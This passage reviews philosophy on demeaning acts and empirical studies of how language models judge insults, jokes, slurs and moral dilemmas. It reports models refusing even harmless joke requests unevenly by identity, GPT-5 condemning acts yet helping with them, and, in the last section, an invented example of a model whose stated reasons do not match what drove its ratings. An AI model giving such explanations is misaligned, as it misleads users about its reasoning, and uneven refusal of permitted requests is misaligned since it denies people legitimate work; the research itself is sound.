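Hellman's main evidence is the treatment of Rosa Parks and Nelson Mandela, which she thinks demeaned them without humiliating them. She adds that people who are emotionally unaffected by such treatment "still have cause for complaint". Feeling humiliated doesn't prove that someone was wronged either. Hellman borrows an example from the political theorist Rachel Bayefsky, who points out that white Southerners complained of humiliation when they had to mix with black people as equals. Even if they did feel humiliated, nobody had wronged them.

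But Parks and Mandela both knew what the authorities were doing to them. Their cases support the claim about people who aren't hurt, but don't settle the question about people who don't notice. In a closer case from the philosophy of dignity, carers leave a woman with a serious cognitive impairment naked in public view. She feels no humiliation, yet it is hard to believe that they have done nothing to her.

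Someone could resist the opening definition by keeping humiliation at the centre and treating Parks as an exception. Hellman considers several ways Bruce Ackerman, whose humiliation account she criticises, could do this. He could say that segregation humiliated most of the people subject to it, even if it didn't humiliate Parks. Or he could say that the bus driver tried to humiliate her, and that attempts are wrong because the completed act would be. Hellman replies that the first answer overlooks the wrong to Parks herself, and that the second treats her as a marginal case when she seems a central one. The appeal to attempts also has a problem with unheard remarks, because a surgeon who waits until the nurse has left the room before making one isn't trying to humiliate her.

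One objection to the claim about conventions is that meanings depend on feelings in the long run. If no one had ever felt belittled by a comparison with children, "let the adults talk" would not be a put-down. Hellman can accept this, because a convention can grow out of how people usually react and still apply to somebody who reacts differently. Disagreement over what a practice means is a harder problem for her. She says that judges should look for the best interpretation of a practice in its culture, but grants that people still dispute whether separate schools for girls and boys denigrate girls. When observers disagree, the target's reaction may be some of the best evidence.

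Hellman's comparison with giving orders supports the claim about power, since a boss has still given an order if the employee refuses it. But the comparison works badly when the target doesn't know about the remark. A boss who shouts instructions down a dead phone line has only tried to give an order, so by the same reasoning the surgeon has only tried to demean a nurse who can't hear. Demotion may be a better comparison, because a manager can demote someone on Friday without that person finding out until Monday. The surgeon's remark is like a demotion if the colleagues who hear it decide, in effect, how seriously to take the nurse. If the surgeon mutters it in an empty corridor, it is more like an order that nobody hears. So the argument is more convincing when there are onlookers.

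The most disputed premise is that demeaning a person always wrongs her. Many people believe that an act wrongs someone only if it sets back their interests. They can still condemn any insult that lowers the nurse's standing with her colleagues, even if she never hears it. But suppose the colleagues think less of the surgeon and no less of the nurse, and the nurse never finds out. People who hold this view can then reply that the surgeon showed bad character but did not wrong the nurse, as with the employer whose hidden prejudice harmed nobody.

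The nurse's likely reaction to finding out is a reason to doubt this. She would probably think that she had been wronged last month, not when her colleague told her. The defender can reply that she has discovered only what the surgeon thinks of her, and that this is upsetting enough. Alternatively, the defender can follow Sangiovanni and count being recognised as valuable among a person's interests. That gives the intuitive verdict, but every demeaning act then sets back an interest by definition, and the principle no longer rules anything out. The argument therefore shows fairly convincingly that a target needn't feel hurt to be wronged. Whether an insult without any effects wrongs its target depends on whether one accepts that people can be wronged without a setback to their interests in the ordinary sense.

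### How a victim's humiliation affects people's judgements

People seem to give the victim's feelings some weight in ordinary judgements. Psychologists in Australia asked 71 people in Britain to read 44 one-sentence cases of offensive treatment, nearly all of them demeaning acts in the sense used here. In one, Sarah's dyslexia makes her take a while over a briefing, and her boss yells at her for being too slow. In another, a supervisor mocks the way Lisa walks with two canes. Participants rated whether each case was more about a lack of respect or a lack of dignity, from 1 (much more about respect) to 6 (much more about dignity).

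Everyone rated three versions of each case. The basic version did not mention the victim's feelings. Another added that the treatment made the victim feel humiliated, ashamed or something similar, and a third added that it made the victim feel angry or irritated. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that humiliation would move the ratings towards dignity. They based this on recent philosophical theories that violations of dignity, unlike other kinds of disrespect, degrade or humiliate their victims.

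| Comparison | Average shift towards dignity | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliation instead of no stated emotion | +0.22 | 0.06 to 0.37 | 4.11 |
| Anger instead of no stated emotion | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Humiliation instead of anger | +0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 84.75 |

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

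A Bayes factor of 4.11 means that the results were about four times as probable if humiliation shifts the ratings as if it doesn't. The odds that the effect is real are the odds before seeing the data multiplied by this factor. Someone who began at even odds would end at 4.11 to 1, or about 80%, and a sceptic who began at 1 to 10 would end at about 29%. A factor below 1 is evidence against an effect, so 0.275 means that the anger results were about 3.6 times as probable if anger makes no difference. The factor of 84.75 would take someone from even odds to almost 99%. It is much larger than 4.11 even though the shifts are similar, because Bayes factors rise steeply as an estimate moves further from zero relative to its uncertainty.

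There is moderate evidence that humiliation matters compared with saying nothing about the victim's feelings, and strong evidence that it matters more than anger. In a follow-up, participants rated dignity and respect on separate scales. Humiliation again raised the dignity ratings, and it raised them more than the respect ratings, so the original result is less likely to have come from forcing people to choose between the two.

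The victim's reported feelings had only a small effect, about a fifth of a point on a six-point scale. Insults about appearance scored about 0.6 points higher than insults about conduct, and cases that mentioned a disability or another vulnerability scored about 0.5 points higher than the rest. These two comparisons are less tightly controlled than the one for emotion, because the cases also differed in other ways. Even so, they suggest that whether people see an attack on dignity depends more on the content of the insult and the person it is aimed at than on the victim's reported feelings.

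This doesn't show that Hellman is wrong about what makes an act demeaning. Participants were classifying offences, and a case can be more about dignity without being worse. They may also have used Sarah's humiliation as a clue to how contemptuous the boss sounded, which would make her feelings evidence of the remark's meaning and not part of the wrong. Participants were never told that the victim noticed nothing, so the study doesn't show how people judge insults that go unnoticed.

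### Taboo acts that harm nobody

The closest evidence on how language models judge wrongs that nobody feels injured by comes from cases without an insult. Psychologists have long used taboo acts, such as consensual incest or eating a dead body, to study moral dumbfounding, which *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* defines as defending a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it.

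*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, on cases of this kind. The models judged the acts much as people do, but condemned them slightly less and were slightly less inclined to stop them. The models' ratings of how much an act would bother them predicted how wrong they rated it, but their ratings of its harm did not. The paper treats bother as the counterpart of an emotional reaction and concludes that a model can acquire the structure of human moral intuition from language alone.

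If models judged insults in the same way, they would rate the unheard versions of the surgeon's remark about as high as the heard ones, because the words sound equally unpleasant. A model that judged by harm would rate the unheard versions much lower. But the result may depend a lot on the choice of cases. Researchers select these acts because they harm nobody, so harm ratings may vary too little to predict anything. "Bothersome" and "wrong" are also close in meaning for taboo acts, and a model could link them just because people often use them together.

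Harm did matter in a different set of cases. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, to rate moral vignettes for harm and for how much they deserved condemnation. The two ratings rose together, but this is only a correlation, and the researchers did not measure bother. The two studies are compatible if models judge by harm when a case involves it and can still condemn harmless acts.

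The taboo results may not apply to an unnoticed insult. In the incest case, both people know what is happening and agree to it, whereas the nurse is unaware of the insult and hasn't agreed to it. An insult also treats a person as having lower worth, which eating a dead dog doesn't do. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychology, disgust is a response to the broken norm itself, while anger is a response to what the person intended. People find it hard to justify disgust but not anger, so dumbfounding may be much less common outside cases about purity. An insult is more likely to provoke anger, so the surgeon's intention would matter more than intention does in a taboo act.

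*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* gives a further reason. People learn that taboo acts are wrong with very little discussion, because the usual response is to express disgust and change the subject. But insults come up constantly in novels, advice columns and disciplinary hearings, where people explain at length why they were wrong. A model trained on this text has seen many more reasons for condemning the surgeon than for condemning the dog's owner. *Just wrong?* notes that even in research on people, most published work on dumbfounding uses a single story about a brother and sister.

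The dead-dog study also tested how GPT-5 responds when asked to help with the acts it judges. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when asked directly to make them possible, which the paper describes as a serious gap between judgement and action. It always refused in a comparison case where the person openly stated a malicious aim. Harvard's Ash Center reports a similar mismatch in Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, which describe themselves as conflicted about a dilemma but then choose decisively.

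Someone can consistently condemn an act and still help with it. A librarian may think a book is vile but fetch it on the principle that adults can read what they like. GPT-5's refusal to help with malice fits a similar principle of blocking acts that threaten someone and tolerating those that don't. But that principle would have an unwelcome result for demeaning acts. Suppose someone asks for cruel nicknames for a colleague, to share in a private chat the colleague will never see. A model that checks for visible injury might call the nicknames wrong but write them anyway. Or it might treat the contempt in the request as malice and refuse. We can't tell which from the taboo cases, because they have no target.

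### Testing whether awareness or hurt matters to a model

No published experiment appears to have given a language model two versions of an insult that differ only in whether the target notices it or is hurt by it. This makes perception the least tested of the three factors. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes a case that could be adapted for such a test, in which a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee he passes on the subway. The case has a wrongness rating of 3.4 on a five-point scale, slightly above the 3.3 for a man who stops his wife from leaving home. It is unclear whether the amputee hears the boy, but a few extra words could specify either version.

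Other stories specify what the affected person knows, but that person is always unaware of the truth. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which compares models' moral reasoning across languages, someone praises a friend's mediocre creative project and encourages the friend to continue. The friend's ignorance is part of the deception, so making the friend aware of the truth would change the act itself. An insult works better for testing the effect of awareness because the words can stay the same whether or not the target hears them.

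Consent has received a little more attention. Arbel used language models to repeat three published experiments on lay judgement, including one about people who agree to something because of a lie. Leading models, like people, judged that lies about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than other lies that mattered to the person's decision, even though they judged those other lies to have more impact on that person. So what a person misunderstands can affect a model's judgement, at least about whether an agreement was valid.

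Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave models two versions of a sexual assault case. In one, the victim had agreed to intimacy earlier and then wanted to stop. People tend to think less of such a victim, but Liu reports that none of the models did. However, only two of the five models, ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking, gave usable ratings for both versions. Both rated the victim 9 out of 9 each time, so the scale may have hidden a difference. The ratings were also of the victim's moral character, not the wrongness of the assault.

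In Liu's milder case, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it intact or breaks it. All five models, which also included DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated Lucia's character higher when the iPad was broken, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points, compared with 0.5 among people. A misfortune can raise a model's rating of the person it happens to, and researchers should not mistake this more sympathetic rating for a harsher judgement of the act.

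The severity of the harm can also affect how a model judges an act. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early safety evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that a description that played down the harm could lead the models to accept an immoral act. GPT-4 recognised immoral acts more accurately as the harm grew more severe, but severity made no difference to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 overlooked some minor harms, including an attempt to take a rug from a house. It might well have overlooked an insult that upset nobody too, but newer models would need to be tested separately.

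Such a test would have to separate the effect of the target's hurt from the effect of the emotional words that describe it. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to people's accounts of their own conduct, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. The stated emotion belonged to the person acting, and the story gave no reason for it. On everyday disputes from Reddit, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, an added emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shifts.

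If a model condemned the surgeon more after reading that the nurse "felt humiliated", it might be reacting to the word "humiliated" itself. A control version could say that she never heard the surgeon and felt humiliated because she had spilled coffee on herself before the meeting. If the model's condemnation rose just as much in that version, it would not be responding to what the surgeon's remark did to her.

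## Power, group membership and relationship

When the surgeon says "let the adults talk", everyone at the meeting knows who could damage whose career, whether the surgeon and the nurse are friends, and whether staff on this ward often talk that way. This social context isn't in the words themselves, and a model could be sensitive to one part of it and ignore the rest.

Status is a person's standing relative to someone else, including what each can do to the other. Managers will probably listen if the surgeon complains about the nurse, but they may not act if the nurse complains about the surgeon. Status doesn't always follow job titles, since a trainee surgeon in the first week may need the goodwill of the nurse who runs the ward. Group membership matters because people have long treated some groups as inferior. If the surgeon is a man and the nurse is a woman, the line recalls an old habit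 of treating women like children. That association is much weaker when one female nurse says it to another.

Closeness changes what the surgeon and the nurse can assume about each other. After ten years of night shifts together, the surgeon might use the line to make fun of other surgeons who talk like that. The setting also matters. The remark harms the nurse more in front of a patient's family than in the break room, and guests at a retirement party may expect insults that would be shocking at a shift handover. Such conventions can make the line milder, for example if it is a running joke on the ward.

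### When models refuse to write a joke

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 by swapping who makes a joke and who receives it. Many of the jokes belittle a group, so this study comes closer to examining demeaning acts than most research on models' moral judgements.

In the first of three tasks, the models had to write the jokes. A typical request was for a joke told by a wealthy person that attacks a poor person for being stupid. The researchers wrote 80 such templates, half of them openly hostile and half asking for something lighthearted or harmless. They filled the templates with 121 pairings of 33 identities. GPT-4o then checked whether each reply contained the requested joke, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 97% of a sample of 1,540 replies.

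The asymmetric refusal rate compares the two directions of a pairing:

asymmetric refusal rate = |refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A|

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person was making fun of a poor one than when the roles were reversed, a gap of 67.5 percentage points. The table gives the gap for eight pairings and the direction that models refused more often. Kim and colleagues chose the pairing with the largest gap in each category, so most other pairings show smaller gaps.

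| Direction refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny about fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
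| Software engineer about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Teenager about senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

The pattern resembles the distinction comedians make between punching down, at people with less power, and punching up. It also held for occupations. The four models other than Grok refused an average of 47% of the time when a lawyer joked about a janitor and 20% when the janitor joked about the lawyer. GPT-4o also refused in different ways. Its refusals were flat 63% of the time when a white person was joking about a Black person, but only 25% of the time when the roles were reversed, and it often offered a milder joke instead in those cases.

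Swapping the roles changes both the speaker and the target, so a gap could come from either. To separate them, Kim and colleagues also requested jokes without naming a speaker:

speaker effect = refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate for jokes about B with no speaker named

The speaker effects suggest that models' refusals often depend mostly on who the joke is about and little on who is telling it. For GPT-4o, naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25 points. Without those effects, the gap between the two refusal rates would have been 52.5 points instead of 43.75, so GPT-4o refused far more jokes about fat people even when the request named no speaker. The speaker matters more in other cases. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points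 more often when the request named a straight speaker.

Refusals also fell sharply when speakers joked about their own group, and not only for groups with little power. GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people 45 points less often when the speaker was fat, and jokes about white people 34 points less often when the speaker was white.

### Malice in jokes that mention no group

The second task kept the joke fixed and asked about the speaker's intention. The model read that, for example, an able-bodied person says a certain joke to a disabled person, and chose whether the intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. Kim and colleagues scored these answers as −1, +1 and 0. The intent score for a pairing is the average difference over all the jokes:

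intent score = average of (score when A tells the joke to B − score when B tells it to A)

The score ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that the models rated malice higher when A was speaking. For this test, the researchers used 400 jokes with all references to social groups removed. The figures below are averages across the five models, with Grok 4 Fast in place of Grok 4.

| Speaker and listener | Called malicious | Called malicious with roles swapped | Intent score |
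|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to physically disabled | 46.2% | 21.4% | 0.501 |
| Wealthy to poor | 51.5% | 31.2% | 0.397 |
| White to Black | 39.2% | 25.6% | 0.291 |
| Straight to gay | 32.5% | 19.8% | 0.257 |

The models rarely answered "uncertain", so the intent score is close to twice the difference between the two percentages. For the first pairing, this gives 2 × (0.462 − 0.214) = 0.496. Across all pairings, the average size of the score ranged from 0.074 for Gemini to 0.203 for Claude, or differences of about 4 and 10 percentage points.

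A quarter of these jokes are in a style psychologists call aggressive, meaning humour at someone's expense. The rest are friendly, self-mocking or about keeping one's spirits up, and it is harder to see why the listener's disability should make any of those malicious.

The researchers then used jokes that belittle a group to which neither person belongs. When a white person told a Black person jokes about Chinese people, the models called the intent malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when the Black person told the same jokes to the white person. The average size of the intent score rose in every model, by a factor of 1.7 to 4. Kim and colleagues conclude that any mention of identity makes models more sensitive to the difference in privilege between speaker and listener. But the second set of jokes also differs from the first in that every joke is disparaging, and a model's answer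 has more room to change when the joke already hints at malice than when it is a pun about orange juice.

Grok 4 showed almost no asymmetry in most of its refusals, yet Grok 4 Fast had a higher average intent score than GPT-4o for the jokes without a group. The comparison is loose because these are different versions of Grok, but a model that rarely refuses can evidently still judge speakers by their identity.

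### Bosses, subordinates and friends

The third task is the closest to the case of the surgeon and the nurse. A model played the listener and replied to a joke, either with no relationship stated or as the speaker's friend, boss or subordinate. GPT-4o then scored how warmly the model received the joke, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores across the five models for people described by a single trait (sex, race or wealth).

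| Speaker | Boss to subordinate | Subordinate to boss | Between friends | No relationship stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the more privileged group | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| From the less privileged group | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The simulated listeners replied more warmly to jokes from friends. They were cooler towards a joke from a member of a more privileged group, but rank at work had the opposite effect, with jokes from subordinates getting the cooler replies. If acceptance measured how wrong the joke was, the models would be judging the nurse's line more harshly than the surgeon's, which is the reverse of what Hellman's account implies.

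A better explanation is that the models may have imitated how people behave in offices, so their replies don't measure how wrong a joke is. A boss can safely show displeasure, while a subordinate may laugh at a bad joke to stay out of trouble. The same doubt applies to the group results, because a cold reply from a character with a marginalised identity shows the model's prediction of what such a person would say, not its own judgement of the joke. Kim and colleagues had people score 400 of the replies, and those scores differed in the same direction, which confirms that the replies were colder but not that people judge the jokes themselves in the same way.

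### Should the same joke get the same verdict?

Kim and colleagues regard the asymmetries as unfair. They start from counterfactual fairness, the principle that changing only a sensitive attribute such as race should not change a model's output. Applied to jokes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model should treat two cases alike unless they differ in something relevant to the question.
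2. The two versions of each case differ only in which person has which identity.
3. A person's race, wealth or disability isn't in itself relevant to whether a joke is wrong or what the speaker meant.
4. So a model that answers differently in the two versions treats people unfairly.

If whether a remark is demeaning depends on the speaker's power, swapping identities can change more than identity. On Hellman's account, for example, the surgeon's remark is demeaning, but the same words from the nurse are not. Swapping a wealthy speaker with a poor one may likewise change who has power and what the joke expresses under shared conventions. If so, giving both versions the same verdict would ignore a relevant difference.

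The natural reply is that Hellman's condition concerns what the actor can do to the target, and being wealthy or white is only weak evidence of that. A wealthy person who tells a joke to a poor person at a bus stop can't fire, jail or evict them. Her defenders could relax the condition, so that belonging to a historically dominant group gives a person's words enough force to demean. That would also deal with Moreau's case of the student who shuts a female classmate out of a study group. But whether an act demeans would then depend mostly on convention and very little on the actor's power over the target.

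Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can have different implications depending on who speaks to whom, and they say that identical treatment is the wrong goal for judgements of intention and impact. In those judgements, they object to models being confident without evidence. For requests to write jokes, they want one standard, so that a model refuses a malicious joke about straight people as readily as one about gay people.

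Sensitivity to power can justify a gap in refusals of hostile requests without implying that punching up is fine. Suppose a model rates the wrongness of mocking the poor at 8 and of mocking the rich at 5, and refuses anything rated 6 or higher. It will refuse to mock the poor but agree to mock the rich, although it rates both as wrong. Hellman's account also permits refusing both, since the nurse's remark can still be a wrongful insult. The case for a gap is much weaker for requests for a harmless joke, because power matters little when the content doesn't belittle anyone. The published gaps combine hostile and harmless requests, so they don't show how much of the asymmetry is defensible.

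Leniency towards jokes about one's own group conflicts with the strict principle. A joke about white people gets a different answer when the speaker is said to be white, even though nothing else has changed. Few people would call that unfair, because someone who makes fun of their own group doesn't usually claim to be above it. Convention explains the leniency better than power does, because white speakers receive it too.

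The best evidence for the equal-treatment side is that models infer malice from jokes that involve no group. Power may change how a joke affects the listener, but it doesn't determine what the speaker intends. And if the joke belittles nobody, it has no disrespectful meaning that the speaker's power could reinforce. A defender of the models could say that contempt is more common in one direction than in the other. But one detail about the listener would still be weak grounds for judging the speaker malicious more than twice as often, especially when the models could have answered "uncertain".

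A more plausible defence is that mentioning the listener's disability implies that it matters to the story, which might also lead a human reader to look for cruelty. Kim and colleagues didn't ask people the intent question, so nobody knows how large the gap would be in human ratings. Disapproval might also raise the ratings of intention, as in the Knobe effect, but the models would first have to judge that something was wrong with the joke.

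The jokes about an unrelated group fall between the two positions. A Black listener might reasonably take a white speaker's contempt for Chinese people as a sign of wider racial contempt, so some difference is understandable. This reasoning is less convincing for the same jokes between a skinny person and a fat one, where the models also judged the skinny speaker to be more malicious.

None of the three tasks included a question about how wrong a joke was, though the two sides disagree most directly about that. A fairer test of sensitivity to power would describe two people of the same race, sex and wealth, state their ranks and the speaker's aim, and include separate questions about wrongness and intent. If a model followed Hellman's account, it would rate the remark as more demeaning because of the surgeon's rank, but its rating of the stated aim would not change.

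### Reclaimed slurs and other languages

Group membership can reverse the meaning of a word. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves to express solidarity or affection. People take such information about the speaker into account when they have it. In a 2019 experiment, annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told that its author was probably writing in African American English.

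Automated moderation often misses the difference between a slur used to attack someone and the same word used harmlessly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates this with pairs from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. One pair consists of an attack, "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a harmless sentence, "We fought hard for queer rights". When HateCheck's creators tested four systems in 2021, the systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs as harmless, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Swearing for emphasis is common in ordinary text, so the systems had probably seen many more harmless examples of it.

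Sabadin and colleagues ran a newer test on five open systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen messages for safety. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model from 2025, still flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in English. The researchers also measured whether each system scored hateful sentences without slurs or swearing higher than harmless sentences that resemble hate. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

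In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. Larger guard models helped in nine languages, raising the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81. Their AUC stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

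Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety systems. They argue for judging messages by what they do instead of by their vocabulary, but they didn't test this approach. The guard models were also used outside their main purpose, which is to screen requests to chatbots. The test measures language comprehension more than cultural understanding, because a low score in Arabic may mean that a system failed to understand the sentence, not that it misjudged an Arabic-speaking community's conventions.

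The test sentences don't isolate the effect of who is speaking either. "We fought hard for queer rights" differs from the attack in almost every word, and the "we" is only a hint about who is talking. The joke requests that name a speaker from the target's own group are closer to a controlled test, and the models did adjust to the speaker in those. A moderation system given a single sentence without context may not have the information it needs to do the same.

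### How a shared history changes the reading of hurtful words

A mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or may be trying to control her. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) used cases like this to study conflict between friends, relatives and romantic partners. GPT-4 generated 5,772 conversations, each with two backstories. One made a chosen character's behaviour easier to sympathise with, and the other made it look worse. The hurtful lines include moralising, unfavourable comparisons, blame-shifting and demands, so some are demeaning and others are only manipulative or harsh.

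In a study of 120 of the conversations, 91 people read either the kinder or the harsher backstories and rated the same dialogue. With the harsher backstory, they rated the character as a more problematic communicator (by 0.55 standard deviations) with worse intentions towards the other person (0.65), and felt less sympathy (0.92). Ratings of individual lines changed less (0.23). In a statistical model, sympathy appeared to account for part of the effect on how problematic the character seemed, though the researchers did not vary sympathy directly.

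They then asked GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how problematic each line was on a four-point scale. Giving the models the whole conversation instead of the single line generally brought their ratings closer to people's. Adding the backstory had much less consistent effects. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the models' labels match people's, with 100 being a perfect match.

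| Model | Kinder backstory: without → with | Harsher backstory: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 → 48.1 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 → 49.4 | 52.8 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.0 → 46.5 | 45.3 → 37.4 |

None of the gains from the kinder backstory was statistically significant. The harsher one helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama and Gemini much worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemini may have taken a difficult history as an excuse for harmful speech. But in their error analysis, both models rated lines in the harsher condition as more problematic than people did, which suggests the opposite. The models seem to have judged everything the character said more harshly because of the character's bad reputation, including lines that people still found acceptable.

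The human ratings are a limited standard because pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about individual lines. Still, the results suggest that if the nurse had told one of these older models that the surgeon had belittled her for months, it might have treated the surgeon's next neutral remark as another insult.

### Whether context moves models as it moves people

A model can agree with people on a simple case but respond differently from them when a detail changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models. They used dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", rather than cases about demeaning acts. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

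Each of the 302 basic dilemmas came with up to three variations. A consequentialist variation spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing further crimes. An emotional one describes the victims' suffering, for example their terrified screams. A relational one brings the victims closer, so that the hostages become "your family". The possible actions stayed the same. For every version, the researchers asked each model 60 times, using three forms of question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. The contextual preference shift is the resulting change in the probability of choosing to break the rule:

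shift = probability of breaking the rule in the variation − probability in the basic dilemma

A group of 132 people also responded to 20 of the dilemmas, each person seeing only one version of any dilemma. On average, 56.8% chose to break the rule in the basic versions and about 69% in the relational ones, a rise of about 12 percentage points.

| Respondents | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
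|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 dilemmas | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| 15 open models, 108 dilemmas | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 7 closed models, 108 dilemmas | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule. An explicit argument from consequences moved them most and closeness moved them least, the reverse of the order for people. However, the models and people judged different sets of dilemmas, and survey participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties. Models that started with a strong preference for following rules moved about as far as the rest. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering changed its shifts by less than 0.015.

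Sauter and Schirmer then checked whether models that agree with people on the basic dilemmas also shift on the same dilemmas as people. They classed the answers to each basic dilemma as favouring breaking the rule, keeping it, or neither. GPT-4o-mini matched people most often, on 13 of the 20. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched them on only 7. Yet its shifts for the emotional variations correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than GPT-4o-mini's did (0.50). GPT-4.1 matched people on 10 dilemmas, and its consequentialist shifts correlated slightly negatively with theirs.

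Agreement on basic cases therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on how much a change in context should matter. But the low correlations could come from noise in the human data, so they don't show that models shift their judgements on the wrong dilemmas. The study spread 132 people over four versions, so each version of a dilemma received about 33 answers. At that sample size, the standard error of one human shift, a measure of its typical random error, is about 12 percentage points, as large as the average relational shift. Even a model that perfectly reproduced human judgement would have trouble matching such noisy numbers. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation also has to reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and most of the correlations in the study are lower.

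These results bear only indirectly on the surgeon's remark. In the relational variation, the person who benefits from a broken rule is a relative of the decision-maker, whereas closeness between the surgeon and the nurse affects what the remark means to the nurse. So a model could favour family members and still not recognise banter between old friends.

Sauter and Schirmer could also adjust the size of the shift directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the model's activations for a basic dilemma from its activations for the variation, and averaged these differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the variation had moved the model furthest towards breaking the rule. This gave one direction for each kind of context. They then multiplied that direction by a number from −5 to 5 and added it to the model's activations while the model answered dilemmas they had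 held back.

Each unit of adjustment raised the relational shift by about 0.017. On the fitted line, the shift was 0.058 with no adjustment, about 0.14 at a setting of 5 and slightly below zero at −5. The adjustments lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a legal tool might need to be less sensitive to context and a personal assistant more sensitive.

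It is less clear what the adjustment controls. The weighting favoured dilemmas in which context had made the model break a rule, and adding the direction to basic dilemmas, which involve no relative, also increased rule-breaking. A general readiness to break rules would produce much the same pattern as sensitivity to family ties. To distinguish the two, researchers could apply the relational direction to cases where loyalty to a relative favours keeping a rule, such as a promise to a sister, and test whether the model becomes more likely to keep it.

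## Which reasons models give, and whether those reasons drive the verdict

The reasons a model gives for a moral verdict may not be what led to it, though most readers will assume they are. When someone asks a chatbot whether the surgeon was wrong to say "let the adults talk", it will usually explain its verdict, and may mention the surgeon's aim, the nurse's humiliation and the gap in rank between them. But a model can mention a feature without giving it much weight, or say that a feature mattered a lot when the verdict would have been the same without it.

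Suppose a model rates all eight versions of the case from 0 to 10. After each rating, it writes an explanation discussing all three factors and divides 100 points among them to show how much each one mattered. It rates the remark 8 whenever the surgeon says it and 3 whenever the nurse does, regardless of the speaker's aim or whether the target hears it. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

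| Factor | Explanations that mention it | Points the model assigns | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's aim | 8 of 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Whether the target hears | 8 of 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Who speaks | 8 of 8 | 30 | 5 |

When the surgeon is bantering, this model might write that a friendly aim softens the remark but can't make up for the difference in rank. When the surgeon is belittling the nurse, it might write that the hostile aim makes the remark worse. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a user who saw only one of them couldn't tell that the rating would have been 8 either way. The explanations could also leave out something that did affect the ratings, such as the nurse's sex, and a user would have no hint of it.

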